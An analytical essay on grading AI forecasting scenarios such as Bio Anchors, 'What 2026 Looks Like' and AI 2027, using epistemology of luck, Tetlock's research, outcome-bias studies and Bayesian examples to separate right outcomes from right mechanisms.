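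The reply also points to *test-time compute*, the practice of letting a model work longer before it answers. It estimates that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. On this view, part of the recent progress came from something that Cotra's model didn't include. A commenter on the reply argued that the gain was worth about two years of progress and that the method soon becomes too expensive to change the long-run trend. According to the retrospective, too, the gain is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

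The disagreement is hard to settle because gains from algorithms include any improvement that growth in computing doesn't explain. Almost any invention can count as one, which makes the model hard to refute. If test-time compute counts, Cotra had the right mechanism and the wrong number, but if it doesn't, part of her forecast was a mechanism miss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for earlier dates in reply to the report, expected inventions that wouldn't count as gains from algorithms.

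Hansen can be excused for getting methane emissions wrong because he wasn't trying to predict how much people would release. Even on the kindest reading, that excuse only partly works for Cotra, because she was trying to predict when AGI would arrive, and to do that she also had to forecast the rate of progress in algorithms. Her error in that rate counts in full against her date, though much less against her explanation of what drives AI.

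### Rerunning a story

The same test applies to Kokotajlo's Diplomacy story. Its date for useful assistants was off by only a year. But if a grader moves the Diplomacy breakthrough from 2025 to 2022, when it happened, and keeps the story's one-year gap, the story would put the assistants in 2023, two years before they arrived. Correcting the input makes this story's date less accurate, as it did Mitchell's projection, whereas it brought Hansen's and Cotra's models closer to the evidence.

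Howerton and Lessler's formula alone would not have revealed this. To use it, a grader estimates when assistants would have arrived if the Diplomacy breakthrough had really come in 2025. They would probably still have arrived in 2025, since Diplomacy had no part in their training. The assumption error is then zero and the model error one year, which looks like a good result. When a story names a cause that has no effect, the grader can find the mistake only by changing the cause and seeing that the outcome stays the same.

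Kokotajlo could object that the correction is unfair because his story assumed a technique that would carry over to other tasks. Cicero's didn't, so perhaps the condition was never met. The essay doesn't settle this because it has no test for whether a technique carries over. Howerton and Lessler recommend that scenario designers write down how they will evaluate a scenario while designing it, partly to prevent this kind of argument.

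To show whether an assumption or the model was wrong, a prose scenario would have to separate its assumptions from its predictions, state each assumption as a quantity that someone will measure, and give a rule for how the prediction changes if an assumption turns out wrong. An author in 2021 might have written: "Effective compute will grow fivefold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate, and assistants that complete 80 of 100 online errands will go on sale in 2026. If it grows only threefold a year, they will go on sale in 2028." Five years of fivefold growth and just over seven years of threefold growth give the same total, so readers can check the rule and rerun the forecast later. Most scenarios, including this essay, give a single path and no rule for adjusting it.

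The author should also say which assumptions count as part of the forecast. An error about growth in computing should count against the author if they claimed to foresee that growth, but not if they took it as given, as Hansen did with emissions. Each assumption needs a range as well as a best guess. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety group Apollo Research criticized Bio Anchors for using single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. Partly as a result, Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as the current median forecast.

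Even a carefully written scenario would be hard to score because there is only one history of AI, whereas epidemiologists can compare 50 states. The closest substitute is to compare companies. An author who believed that games teach models to act could have predicted that the companies that trained most on games would be the first to sell useful agents. That prediction would have clearly failed, no matter when useful agents arrived. But companies hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent cases would.

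## When a right outcome shows insight and when it shows luck

Kokotajlo expected useful agents by 2026, and they came without any help from the game Diplomacy. He may have understood why they were coming, or he may have been lucky. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about the similar question of whether a true belief counts as knowledge if the reason for holding it is false.

### The case for no credit

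Many philosophers used to define knowledge as a true belief that the believer has good reason to hold. *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) describes two cases that fit this definition but don't look like knowledge. In one, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His conclusion is true and he has good evidence for it, but it isn't knowledge.

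A mechanism miss looks much the same, which suggests an argument for giving its author nothing:

1. Authors deserve credit for a right outcome only if they knew it was coming.
2. Nobody knows something if it is a matter of luck that their belief is true.
3. The author expected the outcome because of the stated mechanism.
4. The mechanism didn't operate.
5. A belief that rests on a false reason is true only by luck.
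6. So the author deserves no credit.

Few philosophers would dispute that knowledge excludes this kind of luck. Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, calls it *veritic* luck and treats this claim as a platitude. In a mechanism miss, by definition, the mechanism the scenario described didn't operate. The other premises are easier to dispute.

A false reason doesn't always make a true belief lucky. Suppose a lecturer miscounts the 52 people in a room as 53 and concludes that her 100 handouts will be enough. Most people would still say she knows this, because any count she was likely to make would have led her to the same conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* lists "beneficial falsehoods" among the controversial cases.

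The stated mechanism may also be only part of the author's reason for expecting the outcome. A story has to follow one path even if its author relied on several trends. In his essay, Kokotajlo relied on cheaper computing and heavy investment as well as games.

Finally, knowledge is a strange standard for a forecast, because someone who gives an outcome a 60% chance isn't claiming to know that it will happen. Readers mostly want to learn how much to trust the author's next forecast, which is a matter of degree.

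### Outcomes that would have happened anyway

On Pritchard's account, an event is lucky if it happens but fails to happen in many *close possible worlds*, meaning ways things could have gone with small changes and the same starting conditions. Luck is therefore different from low probability. In his example, a lottery ticket and a bet that he will win the 100 metres at the next Olympics have equally long odds. The ticket would win if a few balls fell differently, but a great deal would have to change for Pritchard to win the race. Luck also comes in degrees. A person has a luckier escape when a sniper's bullet misses by inches than when it misses by a yard.

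On this account, a writer whose scenario was a mechanism miss (right outcome, wrong cause) has a good defense if many mechanisms would have produced the outcome. Small changes to history would have blocked some of them and left others open, so the prediction would still have come true. Such an outcome is *robust*, and the writer may have understood what drove it and been wrong only about how it came about.

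Philosophers of biology distinguish two kinds of explanation. An *actual-sequence explanation* traces the events that led to an outcome. A *robust-process explanation* identifies conditions that would have produced the outcome through one sequence or another. For the First World War, an actual-sequence explanation starts with the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo and follows the ultimatums and mobilizations. A robust-process explanation points to the alliances and the arms race, which some historians think would have led to war even if the assassin had missed. Both explanations can be correct, because why war came in August 1914 is a different question from whether it would have come without the assassination.

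A narrative scenario is written like an actual-sequence explanation, but in advance, and its author may know enough only for a robust-process one. Yudkowsky (2021) remarks in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that it is "easier to predict an eventual global pandemic" than to say when it will start. An epidemiologist who wrote a story in 2015 about a flu virus escaping from a poultry farm would have been wrong about the virus and the farm, but the reasons for expecting a pandemic, such as air travel and close contact between people and animals, would still have been sound.

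### Velikovsky's hot Venus

Correctly predicting a robust outcome doesn't by itself show that the author understood anything. In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), the psychoanalyst Immanuel Velikovsky read ancient myths as records of real catastrophes. He claimed that Jupiter had thrown out Venus as a comet, that Venus had passed close to the Earth about 3,500 years ago, and that it must still be hot. Radio measurements in 1956 suggested that Venus was very hot, and measurements by the Mariner 2 spacecraft supported this in December 1962. The surface is about 460°C because a thick atmosphere of carbon dioxide traps the Sun's heat.

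That month, the physicist Valentine Bargmann and the astronomer Lloyd Motz wrote to the journal *Science* to point out that Velikovsky had made the prediction first. They disagreed with his theory but thought this success and another, about radio noise from Jupiter, were reasons to re-examine his other conclusions.

Venus couldn't easily have been cool, given its atmosphere and its distance from the Sun. So it seems Velikovsky couldn't easily have been wrong that it was hot, although nobody would say he knew. Philosophers call a belief *safe* if the believer couldn't easily have formed it on the same basis and been wrong. Pritchard acknowledges that this definition makes any belief in a fact that couldn't easily have been otherwise seem safe, however bad the reasons for it. His version therefore asks whether the same basis could easily have led the believer to a false belief. Velikovsky's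 basis repeatedly led him to false beliefs, such as his expectation of hydrocarbons in the clouds of Venus, which are mostly sulfuric acid.

Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* says that Pritchard once thought safety was enough to explain knowledge but later required cognitive ability as well. Requiring both seems right for scenarios too. Authors earn credit for predicting a robust outcome if they based the prediction on something that made the outcome robust. The astronomer Rupert Wildt met this standard in 1940, when he calculated that carbon dioxide would make the surface of Venus hotter than boiling water. His temperature was about 300 degrees too low, but he deserves far more credit than Velikovsky, who had the wrong cause and gave no temperature.

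### What a mechanism miss does to a reader's confidence

Readers can't see whether an author understood the cause, so they have to infer it from the author's record. They can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose an author either has a good causal model or is a good guesser, and a reader initially considers the two equally likely. An author with the model has an 80% chance of getting the outcome right and, if the outcome is right, a 60% chance of also getting the cause right. For the guesser, the chances are 40% and 10%.

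If the reader learns only that the outcome was right, the probability of the good model rises to

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

The reader then learns that the mechanism was wrong. An author with the good model had a 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 chance of producing this record, and the guesser had a 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 chance. The probability falls to

0.32 / (0.32 + 0.36) = 47%

In this example, the wrong mechanism lowers the reader's estimate by slightly more than the right outcome raises it. A wrong outcome would have left the estimate much lower, at 25%, and getting both right would have raised it to 92%.

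The result depends heavily on the numbers. In the table below, each pair of probabilities gives the good modeler first and the guesser second.

| Situation | P(outcome right) | P(mechanism right, given outcome) | Belief after outcome | Belief after mechanism miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.1 | 67% | 47% |
| Many open routes | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.1 | 67% | 61% |
| One dominant route | 0.8, 0.4 | 0.9, 0.1 | 67% | 18% |
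| Surprising outcome | 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1 | 89% | 78% |
| Outcome everyone expected | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.1 | 50% | 31% |

With the original figures for the outcome and the guesser, the reader ends up more than 50% confident that the author is a good modeler, as long as a good modeler would name the right mechanism less than 55% of the time. But if one route was so dominant that anyone who understood the system would have named it, getting the mechanism wrong is stronger evidence against the author than getting the outcome wrong.

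When an outcome is robust, meaning that many routes lead to it, even an expert will often pick the wrong route, so the mistake is easy to forgive. But if everybody can see that the outcome is robust, a guesser will predict it too, and the author gets little credit for being right. Authors gain most when they predicted a robust outcome that few others expected.

The example also leaves out the type of author described by the robust-outcome defense, who understands the driver but has no special insight into the path. If this author has a 0.8 chance of getting the outcome right and a 0.1 chance of getting the mechanism right, and the reader starts with equal probabilities for the three types, then a right outcome with a wrong mechanism changes those probabilities to 23% for the full model, 51% for the driver alone and 26% for guesswork. The probability that the author understands the driver,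 which combines the first two types, rises from 67% to 74%. A reader who considers only full understanding and guesswork will judge the author too harshly.

### Two prophets of the Soviet break-up

The French historian Hélène Carrère d'Encausse and the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik both became famous for predicting the end of the Soviet Union, but neither was right about how it would happen.

In *L'Empire éclaté* (1978), Carrère d'Encausse argued that the Soviet state couldn't solve the problem of its many nationalities. She emphasized the Muslim peoples of Central Asia, whose numbers were growing much faster than the Russians' and who had kept their own way of life. But the Baltic republics were the first to break away, starting with Lithuania in March 1990. In a referendum a year later, more than 90% of voters in each Central Asian republic chose to preserve a reformed union. Kazakhstan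 was the last republic to declare independence, in December 1991.

Amalrik wrote *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* in 1969, and it came out in English in 1970. He predicted that the regime, too old and bureaucratic to reform itself, would start a war with China between 1975 and 1980 and fall apart under the strain. The non-Russian peoples would then break away, first in the Baltic region, the Caucasus and Ukraine, and later in Central Asia. He also expected Germany to reunite. The war never happened, and the Soviet Union collapsed seven years after the date in his title and much less violently than he expected.

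Amalrik has a better claim to insight than Carrère d'Encausse. His trigger was wrong, but his driver had other implications, including the rough order in which the republics would leave, and several of these proved correct. Carrère d'Encausse deserves credit for predicting that the union would split along national lines. She deserves very little for her more specific claim about population growth, which pointed to Central Asia, where the wish to leave was weakest.

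It is also unclear how robust the break-up was. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that nobody expected Mikhail Gorbachev to introduce such radical reforms. Under a more cautious leader, the Soviet Union might have lasted another twenty years. The break-up may have been robust over half a century but not by 1991, so an author who understood what drove it can claim credit for predicting that it would happen, but little for predicting the decade.

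In the table above, someone who predicts a surprising outcome can keep most of the credit despite getting the mechanism wrong, but they should get less if we know about the prediction only because it came true. People remember Amalrik because the Soviet Union collapsed, and others had been predicting its collapse since 1917. If 20 writers each had an independent 10% chance of being right by luck, the chance that at least one would be right is 88%. A reader who hears only about the successful one should treat that success as much less surprising than an event with a 10% chance.

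### Yudkowsky's either-or argument

Yudkowsky's argument for early AI is harder to grade because it allows for more than one path. He was responding to Bio Anchors, which gave transformative AI a 10% chance by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Yudkowsky had offered even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* argues that nobody can derive a date for AGI from brains or evolution. The amount of hardware needed for AGI falls every year as researchers learn more, and the amount available rises, so there must eventually be enough. But nobody can calculate when, because the amount needed depends on knowledge that people don't have yet. The paper compares calculating from biology because the figures are available to searching for lost keys under a streetlight.

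Alexander's retrospective in Astral Codex Ten restates Yudkowsky's argument that AI will arrive before the 2050s, either because deep learning, the current method, pays off quickly or because researchers will find a new paradigm while they wait. Alexander uses "new paradigm" to mean a change that more computing power could not replace, such as the one that made airplanes possible in 1920 but not in 1900. He judges that deep learning paid off quickly and that no such change has appeared, but he still calls the reasoning "basically on the mark".

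An example with invented numbers shows why the argument was worth making. Suppose deep learning had a 50% chance of producing AGI by 2050 and, if it failed, a new paradigm had a 60% chance of doing so. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%, whereas someone who considered only deep learning would have estimated 50%. If deep learning succeeds first, Yudkowsky would deserve credit for the total, but the 60% estimate, which covers the part of the argument he stressed, would remain untested.

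Gettier's other case also involves an either-or belief. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, but no idea where his friend Brown is. He concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona, so Smith's belief is true because of the half he had no reason to believe.

Unlike Smith, Yudkowsky had some reason to believe the half that Alexander says came true, though he seems to have underestimated deep learning. In his essay, he recalls arguing with the economist Robin Hanson that AI designs could generalize without much tinkering for each field of knowledge. He had meant this as a minimum, but he suggests that he had lost sight of that by the time AlphaGo and GPT-3 appeared.

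In the published reply to the retrospective, the author argues that Alexander gives Yudkowsky too little credit, because test-time compute is exactly the sort of discovery Yudkowsky had in mind, though the author concedes that it doesn't feel like as big a break as earlier ones. If so, the path Yudkowsky stressed did partly appear. Alexander disagrees, but in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* he lists test-time compute among the landmark discoveries that led to modern language models, along with the transformer, the design they are built on. Test-time compute probably falls short of the airplane standard, because developers apply it to the same kind of model, but Alexander supplied that standard years after the argument.

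The outcome isn't settled either, because nobody had built AGI when Alexander gave his verdict. On the log score, a forecaster who gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2030 will beat one who gave it 10% by 1.61 points if it does, and lose by 0.59 if it doesn't.

### Almost right, but never almost wrong

Authors whose forecasts fail also make excuses. By the time he published *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock had spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on world politics. In results he published in the late 1990s, experts who had been at least 80% sure of a forecast were right only about 45% of the time. Once the deadlines had passed, he asked the experts how far they agreed with various explanations of what had happened. Those who had been wrong were more likely to accept excuses that he called *belief-system defenses*.

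Some experts defended their failed forecasts as almost right. Those who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed to the attempted coup of August 1991, which better-organized plotters might have won. Those who had expected Quebec to leave Canada cited the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. Other experts said that only the timing was wrong and the event was still coming. Others blamed a shock from outside the theory or said that the conditions for the forecast hadn't been met.

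These excuses can be true. Quebec came close to voting for independence, and "almost right" is a claim about close possible worlds, as is Pritchard's account of luck. But if a near miss excuses the experts who expected Quebec to leave, those who expected it to stay should feel that they were almost wrong. Tetlock found that successful forecasters seldom felt this, and he subtitled a 1998 article on the subject "I Was Not Almost Wrong but I Was Almost Right".

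Tetlock also ran a test much like the Bayesian example above. Experts stated in advance how likely an event was if their own view of a region was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. He then used Bayes' rule to calculate how much confidence they should lose if events favored the rival view. He called experts who draw on many ideas foxes, and those who explain most things with one big idea hedgehogs. When events went against them, foxes lowered their confidence by about three-fifths of the calculated amount, and hedgehogs by only about a fifth. A writer with a single strong story about AI is more likely to resemble a hedgehog.

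People can even reinterpret a failed forecast as a success. In the *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock describes American conservatives who had thought the Soviet system would never change. After it did, they credited American pressure. Liberals had feared that the same pressure would push Moscow back towards Stalinism. Tetlock says neither side had been close to right, but nearly everyone felt they had been.

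Readers make a different mistake when they judge reasoning by its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students 15 descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision from −3 to 3. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that relieves pain and adds five years of life expectancy, but kills 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician had known the same things in both cases. Of eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked afterwards, seven said that outcomes shouldn't count, but their ratings still showed the bias.

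In another experiment, a fair roulette wheel decided the results, so nobody could have known more about the odds than the rater. Students rated the decision to take an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave it 7.5 if the gamble won and −6.5 if it lost.

Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is fair evidence of how good a decision was when the decision-maker may have known something the judge doesn't. A reader who sees only an author's headline prediction is in the judge's position and should think better of the author if the prediction comes true. But when the author has written out the reasoning, the reader can examine it directly and should give the outcome less weight.

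In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. After a success, they also held the decision-maker more responsible (6.01 out of 7, against 5.51) and thought it slightly more appropriate to take the outcome into account (4.44 out of 5, against 4.20). Most therefore saw nothing wrong with judging by results. Even the 44 who said that outcomes shouldn't count gave higher ratings after a success.

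These studies suggest that experts excuse their own misses more readily than they discount their lucky hits. Readers are less forgiving of failures, but they too give successes more credit than the reasoning deserves. Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues tested a forecast with a right outcome and a wrong mechanism, so applying their results to scenarios takes some guesswork. If readers judge such a forecast as they judge a successful operation, its author will get too much credit, while an author with a sound mechanism but a wrong outcome will get too little. When graders accept that an author's failed prediction was almost right, they can check their consistency by asking which of that author's successful predictions were almost wrong.

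## How published AI scenarios have been graded

There are several published gradings of AI scenarios, and most graders break the story into separate claims and count how many came true. This works well for events, but it tends to leave out the links between them.

### Thirty-five claims from 2021

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) lists everything in Kokotajlo's chapters for 2022 to 2024 that could reasonably pass for a meaningful prediction. The list ranges from precise claims, such as the amount of computing used in the largest training run of 2024, to loose ones, such as Kokotajlo's remark that "the hype is building", which is treated as a prediction about 2022.

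The marking scheme came from Arb, a research group that had used it to grade famous futurists. Each claim gets 0 for correctness if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. It also gets a mark for difficulty:

- 1 for something already generally known
- 2 for the consensus among experts
- 3 for speculation that followed a trend
- 4 for a claim that went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed
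- 5 for a prescient claim with no trend behind it

Multiplying the two marks gives a "smartness" score out of 10.

| Chapter | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The post lists totals of 8 claims partly right and 6 wrong, but its yearly rows add up to 9 and 7. The rows also give an average correctness of (19 × 2 + 9) / 35 = 1.34, a little below the printed 1.43. Neither error changes the overall result much. Over half the claims were fully right, and accuracy fell as the story went on.

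Kokotajlo's predictions received an average smartness score of 3.37. Arb had given the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness, but Asimov's predictions were for 36 years ahead on average, while Kokotajlo's were for at most about three. The grader admits that the comparison is somewhat unfair.

Multiplying by difficulty favors bold claims. A claim of difficulty 5 with a 40% chance of being right earns 0.4 × 2 × 5 = 4.0 on average, while an expert-consensus claim with a 95% chance earns 3.8. This scoring suits scenarios better than a plain hit rate, which anyone can raise by predicting the obvious. But the grader sets the difficulty after the event, when a surprising success can easily seem to have been on trend all along.

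The grading took about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. A commenter pointed out that the training run cited for one prediction had used less than a tenth of the predicted computation, and the grader replaced it with a much closer match that the commenter suggested. The grader also changed several marks after showing them to Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, who didn't check every claim. When OpenAI's o3-mini marked some of the same claims, its correctness marks differed from the human ones by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2. The model couldn't search the web, so this difference is better evidence about o3-mini than about the grader. No second person marked the whole list.

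Under this scheme, getting the mechanism wrong counts against an author only if the cause is part of the claim. The claim that new factories would ease the chip shortage did include a cause, and the grader named it among the claims that seemed most wrong. The grader did not assess the step from Diplomacy to useful agents, because the story places it in 2025.

Nardo reviewed the essay in December 2026, when most of the story's five years were over, and found that its technical claims held up better than its political and cultural ones. Nardo didn't mark the essay down either for being wrong about how AI assistants would come about. The review isn't fully independent, since it draws on the 2025 grading and on Kokotajlo's own verdicts in his interview with Collier.

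Nardo's explanation is that forecasters could predict capabilities by extending straight lines on a logarithmic graph, but had no such lines for politics. If so, the method behind the good record may be of little use for future forecasts, because politics and the economy increasingly determine how AI develops. The computing figures in *AI 2027* therefore deserve more trust than its account of what governments will do.

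### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with many more numbers than the earlier essay. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project used them to estimate a *pace of progress*. A pace of 100% means that events are moving as fast as they do in the scenario, and 50% means they are moving half as fast.

For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared. The story has a leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025, but OpenAI didn't reach that valuation until October. By a simple count of months, the rise took six months instead of two, about a third of the story's pace.

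The group averaged over categories such as computing and revenue and got between 58% and 66%, which it summarized as roughly 65%. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing, which was mostly on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on schedule, the other eight would have to average only 53% to give a mean of 75%.

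The group prefers the lower figure because it is less uncertain about companies' future computing power than about what AI will be able to do with it. That is a good reason, and choosing the less flattering figure counts in the group's favor. But nobody had fixed the weights when the scenario came out.

One prediction could be graded in two ways because an error made the group's published graph differ from its forecasting model. The prediction was about *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. On coding tasks at 80% reliability, progress ran at 104% of the pace in the model but at 66% of the pace on the graph, which is what readers saw in 2025.

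By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as its main figure. Some of the rise from 65% to 75% over six months came from new rules rather than from AI speeding up. The group dropped its old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing, and began to estimate separately how much AI speeds up research inside and outside the labs.

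The largest error was about public attention. The survey that the group had chosen as its measure showed no rise in concern about AI, although the group thinks people plainly talk about AI more than they did a year ago. The group wonders whether it chose the wrong measure. It may have, but Tetlock's experts made similar excuses, and the group hasn't suggested replacing the measures on which it did well. Public attention also has little to do with how fast AI improves, so it arguably shouldn't have been part of an estimate of speed.

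### Revenue without the engine

The average combines results that differ, and the difference matters more than the average's exact value. In *AI 2027*, progress accelerates sharply because AI speeds up AI research. *AI 2027* measures this speedup as *uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance multiplies the speed of research on AI software. In the scenario, uplift reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026.

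Revenue grew faster than the story predicted. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion. Todd reports that the story had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion. Uplift was well behind, at only 17% of the story's pace in the February grading.

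After the scenario came out, the research group METR published a trial in which software developers took longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Kokotajlo and his colleagues concluded that uplift had been lower at the start of their story than they had assumed. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project said this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the story has uplift rise steadily from 1.3 to 1.6 over ten months, while true uplift rises from 1.1 to 1.35. The story reaches 1.35 after about 1.7 months, so ten real months cover only 1.7 months of the story, a pace of 17%. Yet true uplift rises by 0.25 instead of 0.30, which is 83% of the predicted speed. The story is wrong about where AI stood in 2025 but nearly right about how fast it was changing. Errors in level and speed both matter, but only a slow rise would be evidence against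 the engine.

The strong revenue did not show that AI was helping to build better AI, because companies will pay for a good coding assistant whether or not it helps anyone build the next one.

### Newer evidence on automated research

Much better evidence on uplift has appeared since the February grading. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. High-level planning still made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as these measures.

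OpenAI published a follow-up in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain part of the improvement.

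The agents' skills were also uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running a finished model for its users. Researchers complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with every idea in a sample of those behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a small-scale version of the scenario's mechanism, in which one model helps design the next.

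Completed tasks don't translate directly into faster research. The Rundown AI also reports Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work would go 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would require AI to help with the remaining 74% too.

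METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to testing the proposed causal mechanism, in which AI speeds up AI R&D. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

The scenario's figure for the end of 2026 is also 1.9, but the match is loose because METR measured how fast benchmark results improved, which depends on computing and staff as well as on AI assistance. If AI accounts for more than half of the extra 0.9, its contribution could be from about 1.45 to 1.9, even before allowing for the wide interval. There was no control group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

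Even so, a grader should now rate the engine much higher than in February. At one leading company, AI seems to be speeding up research by roughly the amount the story predicted, at about the predicted time. This evidence doesn't yet test the story's boldest claim, that faster research will then produce better AI researchers, which will speed up research further, in a cycle that continues through 2027.

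### A speed along an assumed path

The AI Futures Project describes its method in four steps. The group writes a detailed trajectory, waits, checks whether events are roughly on track or "veering off in a different direction entirely", and, if they are on track, measures the speed and adjusts the remaining dates. Any judgment about mechanism has to be made in the third step, and the group has no rule for what would count as veering off. The percentage for speed, calculated in the fourth step, assumes the path is correct.

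The story reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 32 months after publication. At 65% of the story's speed, those 32 months would take 49, which moves the date to mid-2029. The group then moves it to mid-2030 because it expects growth in computing and staff to slow.

Two hypothetical worlds could have the same revenue, computing and benchmark scores up to the end of 2026 for different reasons. AI is speeding up its own development in the first, while in the second companies are spending more each year and AI assistance adds almost nothing. A grader would find the same pace in both worlds on every entry except uplift and could calculate the same date for superintelligence, although the second world has nothing that would cause the takeoff. The same method applied to Kokotajlo's 2021 essay would have recorded the Diplomacy player as three years ahead of schedule.

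Averaging therefore turns a problem with the mechanism into a slightly lower speed, and some problems don't lower it at all. In the story, China merges its AI projects in mid-2026, in a chapter called "China Wakes Up", and rivalry with China is one reason the fictional company OpenBrain rushes to automate its research. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the merger seems not to have happened, but lists this among its qualitative grades, so it doesn't affect the 75%.

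Kokotajlo has used the pace to update his forecast. At a pace of 75%, he expects an *automated coder* in mid-2027, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At 60%, he would expect it in early 2028. He sees an "interesting convergence" with the forecasts from three other methods, which extrapolate coding uplift, revenue and time horizons.

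A simple version of the uplift method tests the engine more directly. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI already multiplies coding speed by 2, that the amount by which this multiplier exceeds 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would raise the multiplier to 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months from August 2026, and gives a date of spring 2028. This agrees only roughly with the pace method, and it isn't strong confirmation because the same people chose the inputs to all the methods. The group concedes that it may have been unconsciously biased. Kokotajlo moved his forecast by only one month because of the pace figure, which seems about right.

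### Risks before capabilities

An independent tracker follows 53 predictions from *AI 2027*. AI agents collect the evidence, and the tracker's creator approves each change. In one 2026 tally, 14 predictions were confirmed, 3 ahead of schedule, 10 on track, 4 behind, 13 still emerging, and 9 too early to test.

The success rate depends largely on how the grader treats unresolved predictions. The creator counts the first three groups as successes, which gives 27 of 53, or 51%. Leaving out the nine predictions that nobody can test yet gives 27 of 44, or 61%. Leaving out the emerging ones as well gives 27 of 31, or 87%.

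The events *AI 2027* predicted about risk and governance were happening earlier than it said, while most of those about capabilities were happening later. Hacking is the main example of an early one. The scenario gives an AI called Agent-2 formidable hacking skills in early 2027, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of unknown software flaws by April 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that worked on the scenario's timelines, also credits the scenario with getting the mechanism right. Anthropic's testers reported that these skills "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". In *AI 2027*, too, training an AI to write code and browse the web makes it a good hacker.

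This is one of the few cases in which a grader has checked how an outcome came about. But the two findings are hard to reconcile. If hacking is a by-product of coding skill, it shouldn't arrive a year early while coding skill is late. Perhaps the scenario is right about the cause but overstates how much coding skill hacking requires. Or coding skill may have caught up, since its best-known shortfall, on the SWE-bench test, dates from mid-2025. The tracker gives each prediction its own page, which makes the evidence easy to inspect but leaves nowhere to record an error in how two predictions connect.

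### Two scorecards for Situational Awareness

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible. It is more of an argument than a story, but it makes dated predictions and explains what will cause the predicted events.

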